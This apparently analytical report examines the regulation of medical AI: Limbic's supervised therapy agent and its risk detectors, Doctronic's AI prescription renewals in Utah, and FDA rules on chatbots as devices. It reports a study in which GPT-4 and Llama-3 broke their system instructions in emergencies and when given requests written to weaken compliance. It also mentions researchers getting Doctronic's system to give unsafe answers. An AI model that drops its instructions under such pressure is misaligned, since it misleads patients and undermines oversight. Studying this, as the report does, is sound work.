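On a telephone call, the software presumably has to transcribe the patient's speech first, and a misheard word would affect every later step. The transcript may also leave out a flat tone of voice or a long silence, which a human therapist would notice.

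Limbic's published study tested each component separately. The table gives some of the scores Giese reports. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the component detects or predicts | Examples in the dataset | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the patient's message | 2,626 | 0.69 |
| Sensitive topics | 284 | 0.63 |
| Attempts to push the agent off course | 546 | 0.84 |
| Drafts that are harmful or break device rules | 1,400 | 0.73 |
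| Drafts that continue the treatment | 26,000 | 0.59 |
| Drafts that improve symptoms more than average | 3,400 | 0.61 |

The datasets seem to include examples that Limbic used to tune the models, so the test sets were probably smaller. Giese would expect an FDA submission to explain how the company sampled the messages, who decided the right answers and what pass marks it had set in advance.

### What the trial measured

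*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) was published in *Nature Medicine*. According to Limbic's summary, 227 participants each had a live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, a language model on its own (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), or the same model inside the cognitive layer. Participants reported problems such as low mood, worry or a lack of motivation, and none reported being at risk of harming themselves.

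Twenty-two clinicians trained in CBT rated the anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard way to assess human therapists. They didn't know who or what had conducted each session. Giese gives average scores of 4.5 for models with the layer and 3.2 without it, and the models with the layer also outscored the human therapists. The layer brought models of varying quality to similar levels. Limbic might therefore be able to replace its language model without losing much quality, although the result may not hold for newer models.

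The company's publicity exaggerates the comparison with therapists. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* claims that 74.3% of AI sessions scored higher than "the top 10% of human therapy sessions". Giese says more carefully that about three quarters of the AI sessions passed a mark that only the top tenth of human sessions reached. A session can pass that mark and still score below the best human sessions.

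Participants' ratings of the AI agents and the human therapists did not differ significantly. The clinicians may have noticed techniques that participants couldn't judge, but they were also reading transcripts, which favours a model that writes complete, well-organised replies. The trial covered only text-based CBT, according to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*, so the therapists couldn't hear or see the participants. Unpacked's patients use a different medium, and Harper told Fierce Healthcare that a recent Limbic study found a stronger bond between patient and agent with voice than with text.

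Single sessions with volunteers cannot measure rare harm or recovery, which takes weeks. If the three groups were equal in size, about 76 people used a model with the layer. Even if none of them came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 4%. The trial also excluded anyone who reported a risk of self-harm, so it hardly tested what the system does for the patients who most need a human.

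To study recovery, Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users of Limbic's existing app. Over about ten weeks, 52% of users with the highest exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with lower exposure. But the app uses the layer heavily in structured therapy sessions and only lightly in open conversation, so high exposure largely means doing more therapy exercises. People who are already improving may find it easier to keep doing those exercises.

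The recovery figures may also come from a small share of the users. Giese counts 8,435 people who sought well-being support through a public app in North America, which leaves 485 others. These were presumably patients of NHS Talking Therapies, a British service that routinely measures symptoms. They used the app alongside treatment by a human therapist, so their recovery is weak evidence of how well an agent works when it conducts the sessions itself.

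Limbic has also run a six-week randomised trial of Limbic Care, a companion app for CBT exercises. The trial paper, *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, reports an improvement in engagement, but the company describes the app as only "as safe and effective as digital workbooks". Unpacked is a different product and may do better. It will need to, because patients can enjoy an app and use it often without recovering faster than they would with a workbook.

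A team at Limbic led the *Nature Medicine* study. Therapist Brief, a newsletter for therapists, headlined its account "Promising, Not Proven" and pointed out the lead authors' ties to the company. Giese is more enthusiastic, but his consultancy advises companies that make such devices. He too warns that the rating scale doesn't show whether patients improve. The FDA's advisers had asked for long trials by independent investigators, and neither the single-session study nor the analysis of app conversations is such a trial.

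### Alerts that never fire

A clinician who supervises through alerts cannot respond when no alert fires. If the patient who missed the birthday is suicidal but the detector classes the message as safe, the language model continues the therapy, and the clinician does not know to check the conversation, even if she is well trained and free to take over at once.

Two numbers describe how well such a detector works. Recall (R) is the share of risky messages that it flags, and precision (P) is the share of its flags that are right. F1 combines them:

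F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Swapping a detector's recall and precision leaves its F1 unchanged. The reported 0.69 fits a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.56, which would mean missing 10% of risky messages, but it fits the reverse equally well, which would mean missing 44%. Recall could be as low as 0.53 if every flag were correct. These detectors would perform very differently as safety alerts, and a hospital cannot tell from F1 alone which one it would be getting.

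F1 also depends on how common the target is in the test. Limbic's model scored 0.61 in the company's symptom test. If half the drafts in that test led to above-average improvement, a program that always predicted such improvement would have scored 0.67.

The risk detector's results depend heavily on the share of messages that are risky, which is usually higher in a company's test than in daily use. Suppose a fifth of the test messages were risky, but only 20 in every 10,000 are in practice. The table shows what both versions of the detector would do with 10,000 messages.

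| Detector | Risky messages flagged | Risky messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.90, precision 0.56 in the test | 18 | 2 | about 1,770 |
| Recall 0.56, precision 0.90 in the test | 11 | 9 | about 155 |

If a patient speaks about 40 times in a 20-minute call, 10,000 messages come from 250 calls. The more sensitive detector would raise about seven alerts per call. Clinics could not realistically staff enough people to review them all, and clinicians who answered a hundred false alarms for every real one would soon stop taking the alerts seriously. The other detector would raise about two alerts for every three calls, which is closer to manageable, but it would miss nearly half of the risky messages.

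A company can usually move a detector between these positions by changing the score at which an alert fires. That setting determines how many clinicians the company needs and how many dangers the detector misses. Limbic has a financial reason to keep alerts rare, since its low payment rates depend on each clinician supervising many patients. This does not mean it has chosen a dangerous setting, and the detector in the telephone service may be better than the one in the study. But a regulator should ask for recall and the number of false alarms at the setting in use.

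Counting messages separately may make the detector look worse than it is, because a patient in danger often gives more than one sign. If the detector misses 44% of risky messages and a patient sends three, the chance of missing all three is about 9%, provided the misses are independent. They probably aren't, because someone who hints at suicide indirectly once is likely to do so again in similar words, and a detector that misses the first hint may well miss the others.

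Clinicians also review the content of sessions, so they may later find a remark that the alerts missed. At 150 spoken words a minute, a 20-minute call produces a 3,000-word transcript, which takes about 12 minutes to read. A clinician who read every word could cover five sessions an hour, compared with three if she conducted them herself. Harper told Fierce Healthcare that the service can "massively increase" the number of patients because it is less limited by the supply of clinicians. That would probably require clinicians to skim, read summaries or concentrate on flagged passages.

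A review the next morning may also come too late. Patients can call at 2 a.m., but Limbic does not say in its announcement how many patients each clinician has or how quickly someone must answer an alert. The advisers' question about inadequate staffing applies here because a real-time alert at night is useful only if a qualified person is awake to receive it.

Limbic could look for missed dangers without overwhelming its clinicians with alerts. After each call, software could show the clinician the few unflagged messages that came closest to triggering an alert. A false alarm would then take her a few seconds to review instead of interrupting a session. Actors could also phone the service and hint at suicidal thoughts, so that Limbic could measure how often an alert reached a clinician and how quickly she joined the call. The FDA suggests that companies in the pilot report adverse events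 and new risks, perhaps every six months. Those reports would probably omit a patient whose warning went unnoticed but who came to no harm, unless someone had reviewed the calls that raised no alert.

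## Prescription renewals without a doctor's review: Doctronic in Utah

A prescription for a long-term medicine covers a limited supply, after which a licensed prescriber has to renew it. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a New York company, decides whether to renew prescriptions. Utah's plan would eventually send most renewals to the pharmacy without any doctor seeing them, whereas Limbic's clinicians remain responsible for each patient and respond to alerts. Seven months in, doctors were still checking every renewal in advance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

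### The waiver and who is liable

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state temporarily waives a rule so that a company can test a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would take no action against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software renew prescriptions. The division also agreed not to discipline a doctor for being named as the prescriber on such a renewal, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

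The permission lets the software renew Utah residents' prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. The software can't start a drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 medicines, including antidepressants, birth control pills, blood thinners and vitamins, but no controlled substances or injections.

Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives a price of $4 per renewal, so the cap would nearly always be $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to the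 office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in the sandbox may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must insure themselves against it or set aside their own funds.

Each renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even if she never sees the case. The office describes this as approval through a protocol that doctors set for the software. UpDoc's clinicians also approve a method instead of each decision, but they choose a fixed rule for a patient they are treating. Doctronic's doctor would be putting her name on a language model's judgments about patients she isn't treating. An injured patient could hold her accountable, but having her name on the renewal doesn't enable anyone to stop a bad one.

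### From the request to the pharmacy

Suppose a man has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine. Under the agreement, his request goes through five steps.

1. He creates an account, and an outside service verifies his identity.
2. He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to his.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a national network with records of the medicines that pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah clinician takes over.
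4. The chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses, overdue laboratory tests and anything else he takes.
5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

Doctronic's AI system must escalate a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the medicine. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system. Patients have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

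Much of this depends on what the patient knows and chooses to report. The list includes both nitroglycerin, for chest pain, and sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, which together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If a man gets his sildenafil from a source that doesn't report to Surescripts and is too embarrassed to mention it, the software can't detect the combination. It also can't take his blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can, as a commentator quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out.

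In its May memorandum, the office acknowledged that a pharmacy record lacks laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and hospital notes. If a hospital doctor told the patient last week to stop a drug, the old prescription may still look active. The office also accepted that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth visit, and ask those who decline why.

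The office mainly argues that ordinary care is often no better informed than Doctronic's service. A covering doctor may approve renewals from a queue with little review of each one, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record could exclude the people who most need the service.

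The office also argues, less convincingly, that the list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most. But the same memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful information in a health record, and the list includes metformin and five statins. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set using blood tests.

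### What 250 clean cases would prove

The agreement removes review in three phases.

| Phase | Renewals | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% each month |

Phase one has a human in the loop. In phase two, a doctor who finds a mistake can phone the patient, who may already have taken the medicine for several days. Fierce Healthcare describes this phase differently, saying the company checks only a 10% sample, which would be 100 of the 1,000 cases. In phase three, renewal becomes an autonomous function in at least nine cases out of ten, which would put it at the far end of the activity axis on the FDA's proposed grid.

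If doctors find no errors in 250 phase-one cases, the software's true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, or about 1,200 errors per 100,000 renewals. If the cases are independent and the true error rate is p, the chance of 250 cases without an error is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1.2%.

| Consecutive cases without an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors per 100,000 renewals |
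|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These limits assume that the reviewing doctor notices every error. In Biro's simulation, the doctors who checked drafted messages noticed about a third of the errors. If Doctronic's reviewers did no better, finding no errors in 250 cases would be compatible with an error rate as high as 3.6%.

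The original count was also spread over 192 medicines, on average little more than one patient for each. The state has since changed the contract so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, but the groups may be broad. The agreement lists nine classes of medicines, and the cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs. If the groups follow those classes, a few common blood pressure pills could account for most of the 250 prescriptions. A rarely used heart medicine could then lose its advance review even though no doctor had ever checked a renewal of it.

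The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum results. The office says its clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a numeric agreement rate before review is relaxed. The office should publish the rate for Doctronic.

### The company's study and the state's results

Before the pilot, Doctronic offered Utah a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Company scientists wrote the paper, and nobody had independently reviewed it, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

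The study provides little evidence about renewals, because renewing a drug such as a blood thinner requires someone to notice reasons to stop it, not to diagnose a new cough. Its measure of agreement on treatment also seems lenient. The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases but the plans in only four, so in at least 91 cases the software and the clinician disagreed about the illness but were counted as agreeing on the plan. Utah's Department of Commerce later cited a match of more than 99% on "prescription recommendations", according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). That appears to be the study's figure for treatment plans, applied to a task the study didn't test.

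The state's results for the first five months are more relevant. The table converts the published percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Doctors' judgment | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second was satisfied | 43 |
| Renew | Neither was satisfied | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
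| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the software's approvals. The state also reports that at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The second review could only raise the agreement rate because, as Fierce Healthcare describes the process, the second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned. Officials told the medical board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agree with the software as often as with each other. To establish this, two doctors would need to judge the same randomly selected cases without seeing the software's answer.

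A doctor who wants more information hasn't necessarily found an error. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and rated the disagreements it had seen as minor to moderate at worst. But if the first doctor's doubts were justified, removing advance review would let through about 9,000 questionable renewals in every 100,000 approvals. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent evaluation.

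The software's overcaution gives Doctronic a reason to loosen it, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. But the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in comments quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The agreement doesn't require the count of 250 to start again after such tuning, even though the doctors' earlier checks would have covered a different version.

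Axios reports that outside security researchers got the system behind the refill service to give unsafe answers, but the state concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and block controlled substances. Responding to the medical board, Doctronic stressed in a statement to Axios that physicians oversee every prescription in the first phase. The statement did not address the researchers' findings.

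### Lapsed medicine and missed warnings

Refusing a renewal can also hurt a patient. The office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles that include cost. That would be about 37,500 deaths, but renewal software could prevent only some of them because it can't make drugs affordable. After three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

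The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued in April that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that he often finds a patient's history has changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a clinician who hears about a headache or rash at a renewal can work out whether the medicine is the cause.

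Both concerns apply to apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list. A patient who runs out may have a stroke, while one who keeps taking it with a bleeding ulcer may die of blood loss. The office proposed that Doctronic ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each renewal, and pass the case to a doctor if the patient answers yes to any of these. It also proposed a first supply of only 30 days and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. The short supply seems especially sensible because it keeps the patient protected while someone checks.

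The state has removed two medicines from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. Its summary of contract changes doesn't mention the new questions about blood thinners, although Doctronic may have adopted them without changing the contract.

How much safety a doctor's review adds depends on how carefully she checks the request. If she approves it from a queue in ten seconds, the software may well ask better questions than she does. Utah could measure what both miss by obtaining full medical records for a random sample of renewals from Doctronic and from ordinary clinics, and asking independent doctors whether anything in the records should have stopped the renewal.

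### A state licence or a federal device

The licensing board learned of the pilot only after the launch, although Doctronic's proposal had promised to share results with it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the April letter, which called for immediate suspension. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that doctors still reviewed every renewal. That was a fair answer for phase one, but the board was also worried about later phases. The two sides have since formed a working group.

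States license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state regulation. They wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. In January the FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's. By July an FDA spokesperson was saying only that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots and was committed to innovation and safety.

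The FDA's January answer is hard to reconcile with its own definition of a device, which includes software intended for treating disease. UpDoc needed clearance for software that calculates insulin doses from a rule a clinician had approved. Doctronic's software can't change a dose, but it determines whether treatment continues. The company might argue that the software only supports a doctor's decision while a doctor reviews each case, but it can't argue this once the software sends renewals to the pharmacy itself.

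Utah can't settle the question because a state can't waive federal law. The agreement leaves Doctronic to obtain any federal permission it needs. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, told Politico that the state would "just take care of our side" and leave the rest to the FDA. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, thought the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or step in later. Doctronic's position under federal law therefore depends largely on the FDA choosing not to intervene, which a future administration could change.

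Medical associations want a doctor to stay involved. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) rejects the idea that renewing prescriptions is a low-risk administrative task. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an economic interest here, but that doesn't refute what Smith says about ulcers.

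Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a Cicero template. Some states have instead passed laws to keep professional licences for humans, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a commentary by the law firm Quarles. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025, which covers AI in general, would let developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

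Utah's officials have suggested that the FDA evaluate an AI system's training and that the state supervise a "digital residency" before licensing it. Doctronic's first term in the sandbox ended in October 2026, and the office must decide on any extension. The sandbox also expanded that month, when Nolla Health began offering first-time prescriptions for acne. The terms, described in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), limit Nolla to eight creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% a month. If the first 100 reviews find no errors, the error rate could still be about 3%, which is easier to accept when the likely harm is dry skin. Nolla also met the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the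 reviews.

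## Prompts that make a general chatbot act as a medical device

Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists the medicines for which the company's software may renew prescriptions. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no such list, so the user decides whether to have it draft a wedding speech or choose an antibiotic. Under American law, however, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose for which the company offers it.

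### When decision support is not a device

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
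3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, or recommends options to her.
4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA takes the third condition to rule out software that replaces or directs the professional's judgment. Software can meet this condition if it gives a ranked list of treatments, but not if it gives a specific instruction. When only one option is clinically appropriate, however, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends just that option, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

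The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreting the same conditions drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued the revision on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

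For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and validated it and what data they used. The output should show how the recommendation fits the particular patient and flag any missing information.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program is still a device even though doctors have time to think and the label explains its purpose, because doctors can't see which facts it uses, which ones drove the recommendation, or whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate.

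A general chatbot would struggle to do better. It accepts any input, and its maker has not validated every medical task a doctor might request. It can give reasons for its answer, but it generates them the same way it generates the answer, so they may not reflect how it reached that answer. Links to guidelines would help, although Chanda's dermatology study showed that a citation that only seems to support the answer can mislead doctors. The legal condition is that the software enables a review, so a product could meet it even if most doctors reviewed badly.

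An open prompt also lets a user cross the FDA's regulatory boundaries mid-conversation. A radiologist might paste in her written findings and ask for a summary with a suggested diagnosis, which is similar to a function the FDA gives as an example of software it would not regulate. If she uploads the X-ray and asks for the same summary, the software has to analyse an image, which is a device function.

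### Emergencies and patients

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition because a professional probably won't have time to check the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can avoid enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device.

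The 2022 guidance put time-critical software under the third condition. The National Law Review reported that the FDA had removed most but not all of that language, and the agency made a correction on 29 January. Several of the FDA's examples still cite both conditions. Which condition is cited makes no practical difference, because software has to meet all four.

A doctor whose patient is in anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, needs an answer quickly and has little time to check it. The FDA's approach lets a company sell software for such emergencies if the software first meets the requirements for a device. But a company that wants to stay outside device regulation has a reason to make its software less helpful in an emergency.

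The law is simpler when the user is a patient, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals. The FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device, though it may choose not to enforce its rules when the risk is low. Adding citations therefore can't bring a consumer chatbot within the exclusion. To avoid regulation, its maker has to argue that it doesn't offer the chatbot for a medical purpose, or that the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules for such products.

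If a doctor and a patient send the same prompt to a chatbot, the answer might be decision support for the doctor but a device function for the patient. The software often cannot reliably determine which of them sent it.

### Instructions that did not hold

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep a general model within the FDA's limits. The study used May and October 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Each conversation began with a prompt describing the model as a doctor's-office decision-support tool that the FDA had not authorised. The prompt told the model only to support a professional's judgment and not to give specific directives, especially in urgent cases.

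The researchers then made three requests in the same conversation. The first concerned preventive care. The second described one of five emergencies: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, a stroke or an opioid overdose. The third was an altered request written in advance to weaken the model's compliance. They ran each scenario five times per model, then repeated everything with a longer opening prompt that included 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

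The table shows the share of answers that amounted to device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment for the emergency.

| Model and opening prompt | Preventive care | Emergency | Altered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, short prompt | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-4, with 48 examples | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama-3, short prompt | 0% | 52% | 36% |
| Llama-3, with 48 examples | 0% | 52% | 76% |

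The preventive-care figures cover only final answers. With the short prompt, Llama-3 at first gave device-like advice in one of five family medicine conversations and three of five in psychiatry, then quickly replaced it with a refusal. An output filter seems to have caused this, although the study didn't examine the cause.

In the emergencies, both models broke their instructions without any special persuasion. The altered request lowered the share of device-like answers in three of the four comparisons and raised it in the fourth. Each percentage comes from 25 answers, so one answer shifts it by four percentage points. The altered request always came after the emergency request, so the earlier exchange may have influenced the reply as much as the new wording did.

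The effect of the 48 examples is also uncertain. The preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) reported only the short prompt and the May versions. The researchers therefore probably tested the longer prompt on the October versions, in which case the model changed along with the prompt.

The preprint described the answers as violating the FDA's requirements, but the published paper calls them "device-like". The published wording is fairer, because FDA guidance isn't binding and neither company offered its model for this purpose.

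Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their table of selected recommendations casts doubt on this. It lists aspirin as a Llama-3 recommendation for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can be dangerous in a suspected stroke until a scan has ruled out bleeding. Either the table contains mistakes or the researchers judged the suggestions leniently.

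Other recommendations were sound but hard to classify under the FDA's scheme. Telling someone to give naloxone for an opioid overdose is a specific, time-critical directive, so it counts as a device function, but it is also standard first aid for a bystander. Weissman and colleagues point out that the FDA has no category for decision support aimed at bystanders. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld this advice, so a low score in the table doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe.

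Both models are several generations old, and there seems to be no published repeat with 2026 models, which may well follow such instructions more closely. The study's instructions were also typed into ordinary chats, whereas a manufacturer could set a system prompt and add filters. Google's g-AMIE, which uses such a filter, rarely gave individual advice in simulated interviews. The comparison is loose because those interviews weren't emergencies, but it suggests that a manufacturer should not rely on a prompt alone.

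The guidance has changed since the study. The exception for cases with one appropriate option would probably not cover the emergency answers, because the software would still not meet the fourth condition.

### Who decides what a chatbot is for

A manufacturer sets a device's intended use before selling it, but an open prompt lets the user choose the function afterwards. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* calls this a "use-purpose mismatch". A patient might ask a chatbot to explain a word in her pathology report. Minutes later, she might ask it to estimate the chance that her cancer will return or to recommend an operation, even though the manufacturer's stated purpose hasn't changed.

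Britain's regulator, the MHRA, decides whether a model is a medical device largely by what its developer claims. Under its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a model is unlikely to be a device if the developer directs it only at general purposes and makes no medical claims, but it probably is one if the developer adapts it for medicine or claims a medical use. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* interprets European law the same way, concluding that ChatGPT's ability to answer medical questions does not make it a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants the FDA's framework to exclude functions that fall outside the legal definition of a device.

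This approach is predictable, and the maker of a writing tool doesn't have to validate it for every medical use just because some customers ask it medical questions. Critics say the approach rewards careful marketing. In *Managing vulnerability*, a paper on young adults with chronic conditions, participants objected that companies sell mental health chatbots as "wellness" products and so avoid liability when users are harmed.

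Part of the problem is weak enforcement rather than the test. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) cites a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots as of September 2024, none with approval from European, American or Australian regulators. Of these, 59% posed as medical experts, sometimes with "Doctor" or "Therapist" in their name or description. Calling a product "Doctor" is surely a medical claim, so regulators could pursue many of these roughly 620 chatbots under the existing test. It's unclear whether a company has made a claim if its chatbot poses as a therapist only in its replies.

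Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Medical use of ChatGPT is foreseeable, since OpenAI claims that more than 230 million people a week ask it about health and wellness (Nguyen, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns*). If each person asked one question a week and one answer in 100,000 caused serious harm, 2,300 people would be seriously harmed every week.

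A rule based on foreseeable medical use could also cover search engines and encyclopaedias, because people predictably use them for medical questions too. A regulator could limit the rule to uses that are both common and dangerous, such as conversations with suicidal users, and require safeguards for those. That would be much more manageable than treating the whole chatbot as a device.

Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that language models that provide therapy-like functions should come under medical regulation. Judging a product by what it does prevents developers from avoiding regulation through evasive marketing, but a general chatbot can perform almost any function once. Going by Weissman's results, this approach would have made GPT-4 a medical device as soon as somebody described a cardiac arrest to it. The approach seems better suited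 to functions that a product performs repeatedly, such as weeks of therapy-like conversation with the same person.

Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA might authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to one disease, or assess the company instead of each product. They acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to test such broad software, and that assessing the company may not ensure that its products are safe.

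**Restricted inputs and outputs.** A company could replace the text box with a few fields or block requests outside the approved use. Weissman and colleagues want new methods that confine a model's output while preserving its flexibility, but these aims conflict. A menu of approved questions is easy to test, but it can't help a patient whose problem isn't on it, and she may turn to an unrestricted chatbot instead. Filters preserve more flexibility but will miss some requests they should block and refuse others they should allow.

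**The professional's responsibility.** *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 study of children's heart tracings, places final clinical and legal responsibility with the treating clinician and institution. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* adds that clinicians have a personal ethical duty to use validated tools. It also reports that 72% of physicians used AI in practice in 2026 and that much of it was consumer tools, so many physicians may already be falling short of this duty. In *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, a taskforce of colorectal surgeons considers public chatbots currently unsafe for direct clinical care.

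A doctor decides what to paste into a chatbot and whether to act on the reply, so it's reasonable to hold her responsible for those choices. But she can't inspect the training data or know when the supplier has changed the model. The trials that gave doctors wrong advice also showed that they miss many errors even when they are looking for them. And when a patient uses a chatbot alone, there is no professional to hold responsible.

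The next table applies the first three approaches to four products, based on judgment rather than any regulator's ruling.

| Product | A device by its maker's claims? | By foreseeable use? | By what it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with no medical claims | Unlikely | Likely | Depends on the prompt |
| Customised chatbot named "Doctor" | Likely | Likely | Likely, if it gives individual advice |
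| Chatbot that reads a patient's records but disclaims diagnosis | Arguable | Likely | Likely, if it interprets the records |
| Hospital chatbot that only books appointments | No | Unlikely | No |

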